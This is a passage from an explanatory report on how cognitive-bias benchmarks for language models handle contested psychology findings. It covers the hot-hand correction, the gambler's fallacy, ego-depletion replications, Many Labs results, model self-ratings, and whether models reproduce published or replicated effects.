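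The free throws seem to be the best evidence that people do exaggerate the hot hand, since they avoid both the selection bias and the problem with bets. They are not decisive, though, because few fans would call a single made free throw a hot hand. The 8-point gap also comes from a survey about an imaginary player, and the wording of the questions may have suggested that one shot affects the next.

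The old answer key, which marked any belief in the hot hand as an error, no longer holds. A new key might mark only overestimates of the hot hand as errors, but someone would have to know how large an estimate is too large.

### Coins and shooters

The gambler's fallacy is the opposite expectation, that a run of one result makes the other more likely. People who hold it think tails is "due" after five heads. They again expect a short sequence to balance out as a long one does.

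Expecting tails after heads is a mistake if the coin is fair, and the hot-hand correction gives no reason to think otherwise. The flips are independent, so the chance of heads is the same whatever came before, and Miller and Sanjurjo's proof assumes this. They do offer an explanation of why experience fails to cure gamblers of the error. Someone who watches many short sequences may remember the share of heads after heads in each, but not how many flips that share came from. This person's average will settle below one half, just as in the table. That makes the error understandable, but a bet on tails still has an even chance of winning.

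It is also a mistake to expect a run of heads to continue if the coin is known to be fair, so the question must specify a fair coin. Suppose one coin in a hundred has heads on both sides, the rest are fair, and a coin picked at random lands heads ten times in a row. A double-headed coin always does this, while a fair one does it once in 1,024 tries. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the coin is double-headed are 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91 percent. A model that expects another head is therefore reasoning well, while expecting tails would be a mistake with either coin.

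Nothing guarantees that basketball shots are independent. A player's chance of making a shot can vary from one minute to the next, and only data can show whether it does.

| Question | Answer marked as unbiased | Does the key survive the correction? |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin has landed heads five times. Which side is more likely next? | Neither | Yes |
| A fair roulette wheel has landed on red six times. Is black now more likely than before? | No | Yes |
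| A player who makes half of all shots has just made three. Is the next shot more likely than usual to go in? | No | No, because "yes" may well be right |
| What is the chance that this player makes the next shot? | 50 percent | No, and nobody knows the right figure |
| A computer game gives every shot a 50 percent chance, whatever happened before. What is the chance after three hits? | 50 percent | Yes |

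The last question shows how to repair the two before it. If they state that the shots are independent, their answers follow from probability theory and no longer depend on research into basketball. But the repaired questions are equivalent to questions about coin flips, so they don't test whether a model has sensible beliefs about athletes.

Repeating the 1985 survey would not make the unrepaired items valid, because it would show only what fans believe, not whether that belief is false or exaggerated.

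### Gambler's fallacy items

Most benchmark items on the gambler's fallacy resemble questions about coin flips, where each outcome is independent of the last. Rationality Check!, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, includes the gambler's fallacy among its economics problems. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) also has a question on it, which it credits to a 2002 article by the economist Matthew Rabin. If an item's wording makes clear that the outcomes are independent, the reversal of the hot-hand finding does not make its answer key wrong.

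A second way to test for the fallacy is to have a model produce random coin flips and check whether it switches between heads and tails too often. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) did this with several OpenAI models, for coins with various stated chances of tails. It measured the longest run of the same result and the alternation rate, which is the share of flips that differ from the flip before, and compared both with the values for a truly random process.

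The oldest of the models, text-davinci-003, switched between heads and tails too often, which made its runs too short, as people with the gambler's fallacy would. GPT-4 did the same, but less strongly. The version of ChatGPT tested showed no clear sign of the fallacy, but it produced too many tails when the coin was meant to favour tails. All these models are long out of date, but the method is still usable.

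The hot-hand mistake does not affect the alternation rate, although it could have affected a test like this one, which looks for patterns in short sequences. In the table of three-flip sequences, the rates from TTT to HHH are 0, 1/2, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 0. Their average is one half, which is the right benchmark for a fair coin. Miller and Sanjurjo confirm that this holds in general as long as the measure counts every switch, whether it follows heads or tails. For a coin that lands tails 70 percent of the time, the expected rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42.

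But a researcher who had looked only at flips that follow a head, and averaged the results sequence by sequence, would have found the gambler's fallacy in a model that didn't have it. Measured this way, a perfect random generator would seem to switch 7 times in 12 in sequences of three flips. After streaks of five heads in sequences of 100 flips, it would seem to switch 65 percent of the time. Such a test should either pool the flips from all the sequences or compare the model with simulated random sequences of the same length.

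Even a sound measure of this kind shows only that a model's flips aren't independent. The same model might well answer "one half" if asked for the chance of tails after five heads. Producing a random sequence and judging one are different tasks, so performance on the first is fairly weak evidence about performance on the second.

### Slot machines

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models play a slot machine and searched their output for signs of gamblers' thinking. Language about chasing losses became more common in five of the six when they could choose their bet sizes, and in all six when the prompt gave them a goal. Some passages described the machine as hot or cold after a run of losses, and others treated a few chance results as proof that small bets work better.

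The paper treats these readings of streaks as errors because the outcomes are independent. The basketball correction gives no reason to change that, because a slot machine's results don't depend on form or confidence, as a player's shots might.

Whether the model knows the machine's odds matters more here. If it does, a run of losses carries no information. If it doesn't, the losses are some evidence that the machine seldom pays, and "this machine is cold" can be a clumsy way to state a reasonable inference. "A win is due" is wrong in both cases, so a tally that combines the two phrases mixes a possible error with a certain one. A keyword search may also count sentences that reject the fallacy, such as "the machine is not due a win", because they can contain the same words as sentences that commit it.

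### Where the old conclusion survives

CogBias, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, appeared eight years after the correction. It has a category of bias called randomness misperception, described as "gambler's fallacy; law of small numbers". Huang and colleagues list the 1985 basketball study among the key literature for this category, but they do not cite Miller and Sanjurjo. A reader of CogBias would think the study still counts as evidence of a human error.

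No score in CogBias appears to depend on the hot-hand finding. Huang and colleagues do not describe any of its four datasets as testing beliefs about streaks, and their score for the family that includes randomness misperception measures only order effects. The outdated citation is a fault in the literature review, and correcting it would not change the reported results.

It could do harm if someone wrote new items from the scheme. Huang and colleagues require every category to have a norm, such as the laws of probability, against which a test can measure deviations. A coin question meets this requirement, but a question modelled on the 1985 study would not, because there is no agreed figure for how much better a player shoots after three hits.

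A definition in *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on AI safety, comes closer to producing a wrong key. The paper describes the hot-hand fallacy as the belief that past successes predict future success, and compares it with a model becoming overconfident after users have liked its answers. Such overconfidence would be a fault, but the belief is usually correct where skill is involved, because a record of success is evidence of ability. This would be true even if no basketball player had ever had a hot hand. If a model has solved the last 50 problems of a certain type, there is good reason to predict that it will solve the next one. A benchmark that based its answer key on this definition would count that prediction as a bias.

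## Do effects that failed to replicate, such as ego depletion, appear in the benchmarks?

None of the main rationality benchmarks for language models tests for ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that people who have just used some of it have less left for the next task. Ego depletion is the best-known example of an effect that other researchers did not see when they repeated the experiment. Most of the findings that psychologists have come to doubt since about 2010 failed this way, whereas the hot-hand finding failed because of a mistake in the original analysis.

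### Radishes, cookies and 198 tests

The psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues introduced the theory of ego depletion in 1998. In their first experiment, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate cookies. Some could eat the cookies, while others had to eat radishes instead. All of them then tried to solve geometric puzzles, not knowing that the puzzles had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the cookie eaters after about 19. Students offered no food lasted about 21. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that resisting the cookies had used up self-control that the puzzles also needed.

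Most later experiments kept this two-step design, with a first task that is demanding for only half the participants and a second that is the same for everyone. Researchers usually report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their early meta-analysis, which pooled 198 tests from published studies, put d at 0.62. With an effect of that size, the average person in the demanding condition does worse than about 73 percent of the people in the easy one.

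That figure was probably far too high. Journals prefer positive results, and a small study gets one only if the effect happens to look large. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that other researchers reanalysed the same studies, corrected for this bias, and found no effect meaningfully different from zero. *Cognitive Reserve?* adds that the estimate changed sign under one method of correction.

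Hagger then organised a preregistered replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Did the tasks deplete anyone?

Defenders of the theory replied that the replication had not tired people out. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a researcher whom the organisers consulted recalls suggesting several procedures that had worked before, all of which the organisers rejected because they wanted something simple and preferably fast. On this account, ego depletion is a kind of fatigue, so a quick task can't produce much of it. But according to *Developing an open science ‘mindset’*, which gives the organisers' side, Baumeister and his colleagues supported the protocol when asked.

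*A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Dang, 2016), a commentary with the same title as the study it criticises, objects more specifically that the replication left out part of the original task. In the original, participants cross out every letter e in a text until this becomes a habit. Half of them then get complicated new rules and have to override the habit. The replication used the complicated rules without first building the habit, so participants did not have to override it, which was arguably the part that needed self-control.

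Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* suggests that no one would have questioned the task if the result had been positive. That is probably true, but the objection could still be right. To find out, researchers needed to let people who believed in the effect choose the tasks.

*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Experts on depletion proposed the tasks, and the laboratories rated beforehand how well each would work. Each participant completed one of two procedures. In the first, everyone formed a habit by crossing out every e for seven minutes, after which half continued and half switched to rules that depended on nearby vowels. Everyone then tried to trace figures, most of them impossible, until they gave up. In the second, participants wrote about a recent trip for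 five minutes, half of them without using any word that contained an A or an N. They then answered estimation questions, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

The effect was 0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30. Vohs and colleagues had chosen 0.30 in advance as a compromise between 0.62 and 0.04. This analysis left out 30 percent of participants under rules also set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08, which is statistically significant but tiny.

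Participants given the demanding tasks reported much more effort than those given the easy versions (d = 1.64), but only slightly more fatigue (d = 0.24). An exploratory analysis also found a larger depletion effect among people who reported more fatigue, so a defender of ego depletion can still argue that the tasks were hard without being tiring. But the writing task, which felt far harder than its easy version, had an effect of 0.01 on later self-control, while the milder letter task had an effect of 0.12. The two procedures measured self-control differently, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the theory would lead one to expect a larger effect from the writing task.

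Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the study does not settle whether ego depletion exists. Critics can always raise an objection like this unless researchers agree beforehand on how to tell that a task has depleted people. If the only accepted sign is that people do worse afterwards, a failed replication cannot count against the theory, because critics can always say that the task did not deplete anyone.

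Other large tests have not reproduced the original effect size. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* describes a failure to find the effect in Many Labs 3, one of a series of projects in which many laboratories run the same studies. Dang later led a replication with 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, published in 2021. Participants first did the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of words that spell other colours. The replication found a small but significant effect of 0.10. A small effect may therefore exist, at perhaps a sixth of the size that made the theory famous.

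### What the item lists contain

Ego depletion and social priming are both absent from the five benchmarks described earlier: CogBench, Rationality Check!, CogBias, the 30 biases of Malberg and colleagues, and the eight of Knipper and colleagues. Social priming is the claim that brief exposure to a word or picture changes people's later behaviour without their noticing. In the most famous example, students walked more slowly down a corridor after reading words associated with old age. Other laboratories have had great difficulty repeating many such results.

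Knipper and colleagues' rule against poorly replicated effects would probably have excluded both. Malberg and colleagues had no such rule, but neither effect is among the 35 candidates they print. They dropped three of these because they could not see how to test a language model for them, regardless of whether the human findings were sound. One was the placebo effect, the ninth most discussed in management publications. They kept risk compensation, although the review they cite found that people show it in some settings and not in others.

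Ego depletion would probably have failed the same practical test, since models, as Zhou and colleagues point out, can work continuously without fatigue. A researcher could still try an analogue, because earlier text in a conversation remains part of a model's input. The researcher could have a model write a story without the letters A and N, then estimate the number of seeds in a watermelon, and compare its estimates with those it gives after writing an ordinary story. If the estimates got worse, that would be a real defect that matters to anyone who uses the model for long jobs. But the cause might be the extra text or the leftover instruction to avoid two letters, and nothing would connect the defect to a limited store of willpower.

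Ego depletion also doesn't violate a norm of rationality. It is a claim about how people function, and someone who shows the effect has not given a wrong answer. In the 1998 experiment, the students who quit early arguably did better than those who kept trying, since the puzzles were impossible.

Ego depletion and social priming do not appear in the benchmarks. A benchmark needs responses that can be scored as right or wrong, and judgment problems supply these far more readily than experiments on willpower. If a benchmark had included ego depletion, the failed replications would have removed the basis for any claim that a model tires as people do, but they would not have made its answer key wrong, because the task would not have had one.

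### How judgment effects fared

The judgment effects that benchmarks do use could also have failed to replicate. The first two Many Labs projects are a good check because they tested both judgment and priming effects with the same procedure. The first, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated clearly and one weakly. The two that failed were both priming effects. A small American flag in a photograph was supposed to make people's political views more conservative, and a faint image of banknotes was supposed to make people more favourable to the existing social system.

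*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 effects with 15,305 people in 125 samples. Only 15 were significant in the original direction, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. The effects below come from both projects.

| Effect | Project | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: a number in a preceding question pulls estimates towards it (four questions) | First | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
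| Gambler's fallacy: people who see three sixes rolled assume a longer run of earlier rolls | First | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Sunk costs: people are keener to attend a game if they paid for the ticket | First | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Flag priming | First | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Money priming | First | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| "Less is better": a small but generous-looking gift seems more generous than a costlier one | Second | 0.69 | 0.78 |
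| Incidental anchoring: a number in a product's name pulls estimates about it | Second | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Moral cleansing: copying out an account of a bad deed makes cleaning products more appealing | Second | About 1 | 0.00 |

Framing effects also replicated in both projects, though they were smaller than first reported. Judgment effects clearly did better than priming, but not all of them replicated. Incidental anchoring almost disappeared, and the effect of asking people which option to reject, instead of which to choose, went slightly in the opposite direction from the original finding.

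The details of an item therefore matter more than its label. Malberg and colleagues' marketing-budget item, which begins with a question about 87 percent, resembles the version of anchoring that replicated strongly. An item with 87 in the product's name would resemble the version that didn't, but a benchmark could easily label both "anchoring".

A replication can also find more bias in people than the original study did, as happened with anchoring. Suppose a model's anchoring effect, measured on the same questions, had a d of 1. The model would be slightly more biased than people by the original figure of 0.93, but less than half as biased by the highest of the new figures, 2.42. A benchmark that used the old figure would therefore overstate the model's bias relative to people, even though the human effect replicated better than almost any other.

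### Asking a model how rational it is

Some of the weakest human measures in the benchmarks are weak for reasons other than failed replication. Rationality Check! uses self-description questionnaires with questionable answer keys, and it is unclear what a model's replies to them are evidence of.

On the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire, Zhou and colleagues give higher rationality scores to respondents who say they suppress their emotions. James Gross and Oliver John, who published the questionnaire, found that people who habitually do this tend to have worse relationships and lower well-being, so it is an odd thing to reward, even in people. On the risk questionnaires, respondents score as more rational if they take fewer risks and see more danger, in recreation as well as in health and finance. A model that called every activity extremely dangerous and refused them all would get full marks.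 Expected utility theory does not support this scoring, since it allows people to enjoy or dislike risk.

Self-descriptions might still be useful if they predicted performance. Zhou and colleagues report both on a scale from 0 to 1 for several models.

| | Self-rated rational thinking | Finding the odd letter set | Deductive reasoning | Causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
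| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Of the five models, Qwen gave itself a perfect score but did worst in causal reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 rated itself lowest and did best. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but self-ratings would have been a poor guide to choosing among these. Most models rated themselves as both more rational and more intuitive than people, which may only mean that they tend to agree with statements about themselves.

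*The Personality Illusion* reached a similar result in a larger test. It gave 12 models personality questionnaires, including one on self-regulation, and then tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and conformity. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction expected from people, which is close to chance. Telling a model to adopt a self-controlled persona raised its self-regulation score but did not reliably change how many risky cards it turned over. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82 percent of its links in the human direction. The study included no reasoning models, so the gap between questionnaire answers and behavior may be narrower in current systems. Someone would have to show that it is before treating a questionnaire as a test of rationality, because for now the score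 describes how a model presents itself when asked to play a survey participant.

The better-than-average effect, by contrast, is well supported in humans. A 2020 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Ethan Zell, covering nearly a million participants, found that people reliably rate themselves above their peers. But we can identify this error only across a group. If 80 drivers out of 100 say they are better than the median driver, at least 30 of them are wrong, but we can't tell which ones from their answers.

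A model is a single respondent, and it may well be above average. GPT-4o, for example, far outscored people on the Cognitive Reflection Test. If it rates itself above the average person at such puzzles, it is right, yet Rationality Check! would count the answer towards a bias. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o and other strong models were much less prone than people to most of the decision biases, but that rating themselves above average was among the exceptions. Those self-ratings could be inflated or accurate. Testing a model for the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others, has the same flaw, since some models may in fact be less biased than the people they are compared with.

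Researchers could repair both items, but they would have to name the comparison group in the question, measure the model on the same ability, and score the gap between its claimed rank and its actual one. The overconfidence test in Rationality Check! already does something close to this by comparing a model's confidence with its actual performance.

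## Do models learn disputed effects from their training text?

Models can learn about ego depletion from their training text even if a benchmark leaves it out. Textbooks, journal articles and blog posts describe famous psychology experiments and their expected results, and developers train language models on huge amounts of such text. A model could therefore reproduce a published finding because it has learned how the participants reportedly behaved, whether or not people behave that way.

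This is a form of contamination, which means that a model's training text includes a test or descriptions of it. Contamination raises scores on a mathematics test by exposing the model to the right answers, but it can raise or lower scores on a bias test. A textbook passage on the sunk-cost effect, for example, describes the mistake participants make and explains why it is a mistake, so a model trained on the passage might either repeat the mistake or avoid it.

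Models sometimes identify the experiment they are given. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) gave six models problems from a 1997 study of money illusion, the tendency to judge sums of money without allowing for inflation. Some answers named the effect, and a few cited the study. In one problem, Adam sells his house for 23 percent less than he paid, after a year in which prices fell by 25 percent, so he has made a small real gain. The models ranked his sale as the best of three in 98 percent of their answers, compared with 37 percent of the original participants. If familiarity with the study affected these answers, it made them more accurate, but the models may simply have done the arithmetic.

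Whether a model recognizes an experiment seems to be a poor predictor of whether it answers as people do. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed models the materials from published experiments and asked for the title of the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title in 29 of 175 cases, but how close its guess was did not significantly relate to how well its answers matched people's. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a smaller check. DeepSeek V3.2 identified a study of moral judgment in every run and GPT-OSS-120B in only 5 percent of runs, yet both reproduced its result almost perfectly. Both usually identified the trust game, in which one player sends money to another who may return some, but neither reproduced how people play it.

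A weakness of these checks is that a model can learn a pattern of behaviour without learning who discovered it. A more direct method is to vary whether the prompt identifies the experiment.

### Naming the experiment

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments rewritten for language models. The prompt either names the experiment or presents the task as routine. The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. The model is given either no personality description or a sentence describing it as warm and cooperative, or as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others.

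That makes twelve versions of each experiment, each with 8 to 12 items and 20 repeats. The released data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments, and Bose treats five of those experiments as usable. The conformity experiment used three models, but the other four usable results come only from gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download.

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. In Bose's version, five scripted participants write the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies. gpt-oss-120B followed them 83.3 percent of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't, compared with about 37 percent for humans. In some replies, the model stated the correct length and then said it would go along with the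 group.

The results below are for gpt-oss-120B with no personality. Zero means no effect or, in the last row, no refusals.

| Experiment and measure | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: share of answers that follow the wrong majority | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Framing: share choosing the sure option when outcomes are gains, minus the share when they are losses | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
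| Anchoring: 0 if the anchor has no influence, 1 if the model in effect repeats it | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost: increase in the share who continue a project after an earlier investment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Minimal groups: share of trials the model refused | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.10 | – |

The framing effect also depended on the name. Without the name, the model nearly always chose the sure option. When the name was included, it chose the sure option in 99 percent of trials about gains but only 38 percent of trials about losses. The effect was larger with invented content, so the model was not just repeating the statistic from the original study. But Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so some detail of the stories could explain the difference between them.

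The name had no effect on anchoring. On general-knowledge questions, the anchor made no difference, presumably because the model already had an answer. On questions about invented quantities, the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose points out that this may be reasonable, since the anchor was the only information available.

None of the twelve versions produced a sunk-cost effect, and the largest difference was about 2 percentage points. The wording of the items may explain this, because they stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Given that information, even a model prone to the bias might have avoided it.

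In the minimal-group experiment, people sorted into groups on a trivial basis, such as which of two painters they prefer, tend to give their own group more points. The main result for the model was that it often refused to divide the points. It refused 24 percent of the time in the named textbook version with no personality, but only 2 or 3 percent of the time with either personality. Bose nearly missed this because the software didn't recognise the curly apostrophes in the refusals and recorded those replies as unreadable. When the model did divide the points, it showed moderate favouritism in the named textbook version. But refusals removed a different share of trials from each version, so comparisons between versions are unreliable.

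The personality sentences also had large effects. In the named textbook versions, the warm sentence raised conformity to 96.7 percent, while the sceptical sentence eliminated it and reversed the framing effect. Bose avoids calling this a simulation of personality. Telling a model that it is comfortable disagreeing with others comes close to telling it not to conform.

The first of the two experiments that Bose set aside tested whether people comply with a request more readily after receiving a favour. It failed because the warm model always complied and the sceptical one almost never did, with or without a favour. The second tested the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their choice. It failed because Bose compared the model's estimates with the choices of a "population" made up of repeated runs of the same model. Those runs agreed with each other far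 more than people do, so the model seemed to underestimate consensus.

### What the name might be doing

The conformity result looks like a model acting out an experiment from its training text, but Bose offers several other explanations. The prompt called the task a replication of the "Asch conformity experiment", so the word "conformity" may have worked as a hint or an instruction. The model may also have detected that it was being tested and behaved as the tester seemed to want. Or it may have learned a general pattern, for example that framing studies find a difference between gains and losses, without recalling any particular study.

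The other experiments help somewhat in choosing between these. Naming the anchoring study did not make the model anchor on facts it knew, and naming the sunk-cost study did not make it keep spending because of money already spent. So a study's name does not act as a general instruction to show the bias it mentions. Training on text about a bias is also not enough to make a model show it, since textbooks routinely cover sunk costs.

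Bose has proposed, but not yet run, a wrong-label test, which would tell the model that it is in an anchoring study and then give it the conformity task. If the model still followed the group, mentioning a psychology experiment would be enough to produce the effect. If it did not, the particular name would matter, though the word "conformity" alone could be responsible. A further version could avoid that word by referring only to "Asch's experiment with lines".

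It is unclear whether any of this applies to other models. The two Llama models in the conformity experiment followed the group less than 1 percent of the time even when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt also included the warm personality, the larger model conformed 46 percent of the time on the textbook lines but only 4 percent on invented strings of symbols. This is probably the best evidence in the study that a model had memorised a specific experiment. However, the Llama models made more mistakes on the symbol task even without a group to follow, so that task was harder for them. Bose also used a single temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), and nobody can confirm that the invented content was absent from the training text.

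A more basic limitation of PsyAgentBench for studying disputed findings is that none of its five effects is a known replication failure. A model that copied the literature and a model that resembled people should therefore both show them. To tell the two apart, researchers need effects that the literature reports but people don't show.

### Effects that failed in people

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and three small open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B) on 14 text-only studies from Many Labs 2. Nine of these studies had replicated in people and five had not. The researchers collected 1,000 responses for each experimental set-up and counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the original direction.

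They wanted to help researchers use models to decide which findings to check first. This would work if models reproduced only the effects that hold up in people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) proposes the same use. But if models simply reproduced the literature, they would mislead researchers, because a famous false finding would also appear to hold up.

Saynova and colleagues say that they are mainly interested in the studies that failed, but their precision and recall refer to the ones that replicated. Precision is the share of the effects a model reproduced that had also replicated in people. Recall is the share of the effects that had replicated in people that the model reproduced. They combine the two in a score called F1:

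F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Their main result is an F1 of 0.77 for Mistral at a temperature of 1.0. Eleven of the 14 studies gave usable data, and seven of those had replicated in people. Mistral reproduced five of the seven and one that had failed to replicate, which gives a precision of 5/6 (0.83) and a recall of 5/7 (0.71).

This result is less promising when compared with simply predicting that every study will replicate. On the same eleven studies, that rule has a precision of 7/11 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.78. Mistral classified eight studies correctly and the rule seven, but a difference of one study is very weak evidence that Mistral predicts replication better.

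The high precision scores are also easier to achieve than they look. At low temperatures the models often gave the same answer every time, which left no variation for calculating an effect. Saynova and colleagues count these cases as failures to replicate, so a model that always gave the same answer would be scored as correctly identifying all five bad studies. At a temperature of 0.1, Llama had a precision of 1.0 but reproduced only one effect.

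Temperature also distorts effect sizes, because a low temperature shrinks the standard deviation that Cohen's d divides by. If a model's average rating is 4 in one condition and 5 in the other, d is 1 when the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, but 10 when the standard deviation is 0.1. At the two lowest temperatures, Saynova and colleagues found 12 effects larger than 4, the largest being 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2, in either the original studies or the replications. A benchmark that compared a model's d with a human one could therefore find the model ten times as biased as people merely because of its temperature setting.

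Temperature can change the direction of an effect. One study tested whether GPT-4o judges students more likely to be called on in class when they have not prepared. The effect was significant in one direction at a temperature of 0.5 and in the opposite direction at 1.0.

The results for individual studies are better evidence of what the models had learned. In a 2001 study, people choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star were keener on the kiss when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting whichever they chose. Many Labs 2 found the opposite effect. GPT-4o reproduced the 2001 effect at all three temperatures tested. At a temperature of 1.0, it reproduced five effects, three of which had failed to replicate in people.

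That result suggests the model follows the literature, but its result for the choose-or-reject effect, which also reversed in Many Labs 2, suggests the opposite. In the original experiment, people were more likely to award custody to a parent with striking good and bad points than to an average parent, and also more likely to deny it to that parent. Llama showed the reversed effect at all four temperatures.

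Even a perfect match with the human replications would be hard to interpret. Many Labs 2 came out in 2018, before all four models were trained, so their training text may have included its results. A model that correctly shows no effect might be responding as people do, or it might have learned the result from a newer article.

### Too many effects and too few

In a much larger project, Cui, Li and Zhou ran dozens of published psychology experiments on GPT-4. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports that the project reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects and 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The effects were often larger than in people.

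The figure for main effects is suspiciously high. In the replications of 274 claims described earlier, 55% held up. If the same share of 100 findings were sound and a model reproduced 77 of the 100, at least 22 of those 77 would be findings that fail in people. Cui and colleagues used different experiments from the large human replication projects, so this calculation is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a model reproducing what psychologists published.

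GPT-4 also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none, so it cannot have copied these effects from those papers. Perhaps the model reacts to any difference between two versions of a task, including differences that people ignore. With a thousand nearly identical responses per condition, even a trivial reaction will be statistically significant.

For classic biases, the problem is the reverse. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested simulated participants, each made by giving a model a real person's earlier survey answers and asking it to respond as that person. These people came from a sample of 2,058 Americans who had also completed the bias experiments. Zhang and Ma checked 16 effects against this sample's results rather than the original studies', so the comparison doesn't rely on outdated human figures.

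| Model | Effects reproduced, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 11 |

The simulated participants were generally too rational. When asked how many countries there are in Africa, the models largely ignored the anchor, and several gave the correct answer of 54 more than 90 percent of the time. In a task where the best strategy is to pick the more likely outcome every time, every model did so, but only 30 percent of people did. In a standard problem about harm from acting and from failing to act, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine, but Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of only 0.2 to 9.4 percent for five of the models. The sunk-cost effect was reversed in every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash.

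The models mostly did not show these biases, even though the biases are among the most written-about findings in psychology and the models had instructions to imitate particular people. Zhang and Ma suggest that training models to give helpful and correct answers may suppress the intuitive ones, but they have not tested this explanation. If it is right, the training text can supply both the bias and the correction, and later training favours the correction.

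### The published effect or the real one?

Models do not consistently follow either the published effect or the one that replicates. GPT-4o's choice of the kiss and the high success rate in Cui and colleagues' project suggest that published findings have some influence. But models have also shown effects where papers reported none and avoided the sunk-cost effect when the prompt named it, which would not happen if they followed the literature closely. The evidence that models follow the effects that replicate is even weaker, since it comes mostly from Saynova and colleagues' 14 studies and a scoring rule that favors models that give the same answer every time.

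A test that could settle the matter needs three kinds of finding, because each explanation predicts a different pattern across them.

| What the model does | Effect that replicated in people | Published effect that failed in people | Effect that neither the original study nor a large replication found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the literature | Shows it | Shows it | Does not show it |
| Responds as people do | Shows it | Does not show it | Does not show it |
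| Gives the textbook's correct answer | Does not show it | Does not show it | Does not show it |
| Reacts to any change in the task | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it |

Most existing studies fill in only part of this table. Liu and colleagues chose 12 studies for their well-replicated effects, which makes the human comparison reliable but leaves out the second and third kinds. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) covers 133 findings from 45 experiments and includes null results, but it checks the model against the original papers, so a model that reproduced a false finding would count as a success.

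To test this, the original studies should have appeared before the model's training text was collected, and the human replications should have finished afterwards. The model could then have learned the published result but not that it failed to replicate. Ego depletion is no longer suitable, because a current model may well have also learned from articles about the failed replications.

Researchers should also run each experiment with and without its name, and in new words. Rewording alone can mislead if the new version still resembles the old one. Schröder and colleagues changed one letter in a moral scenario, so that somebody cut off an elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". People's average rating rose from −2.9, clearly immoral, to 0.5, roughly neutral, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.9 to −3.8. If a small change like this should remove the human effect but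 the model still shows it, the model is probably responding to the familiar text.

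## If framing effects replicate, is a changed answer still an error?

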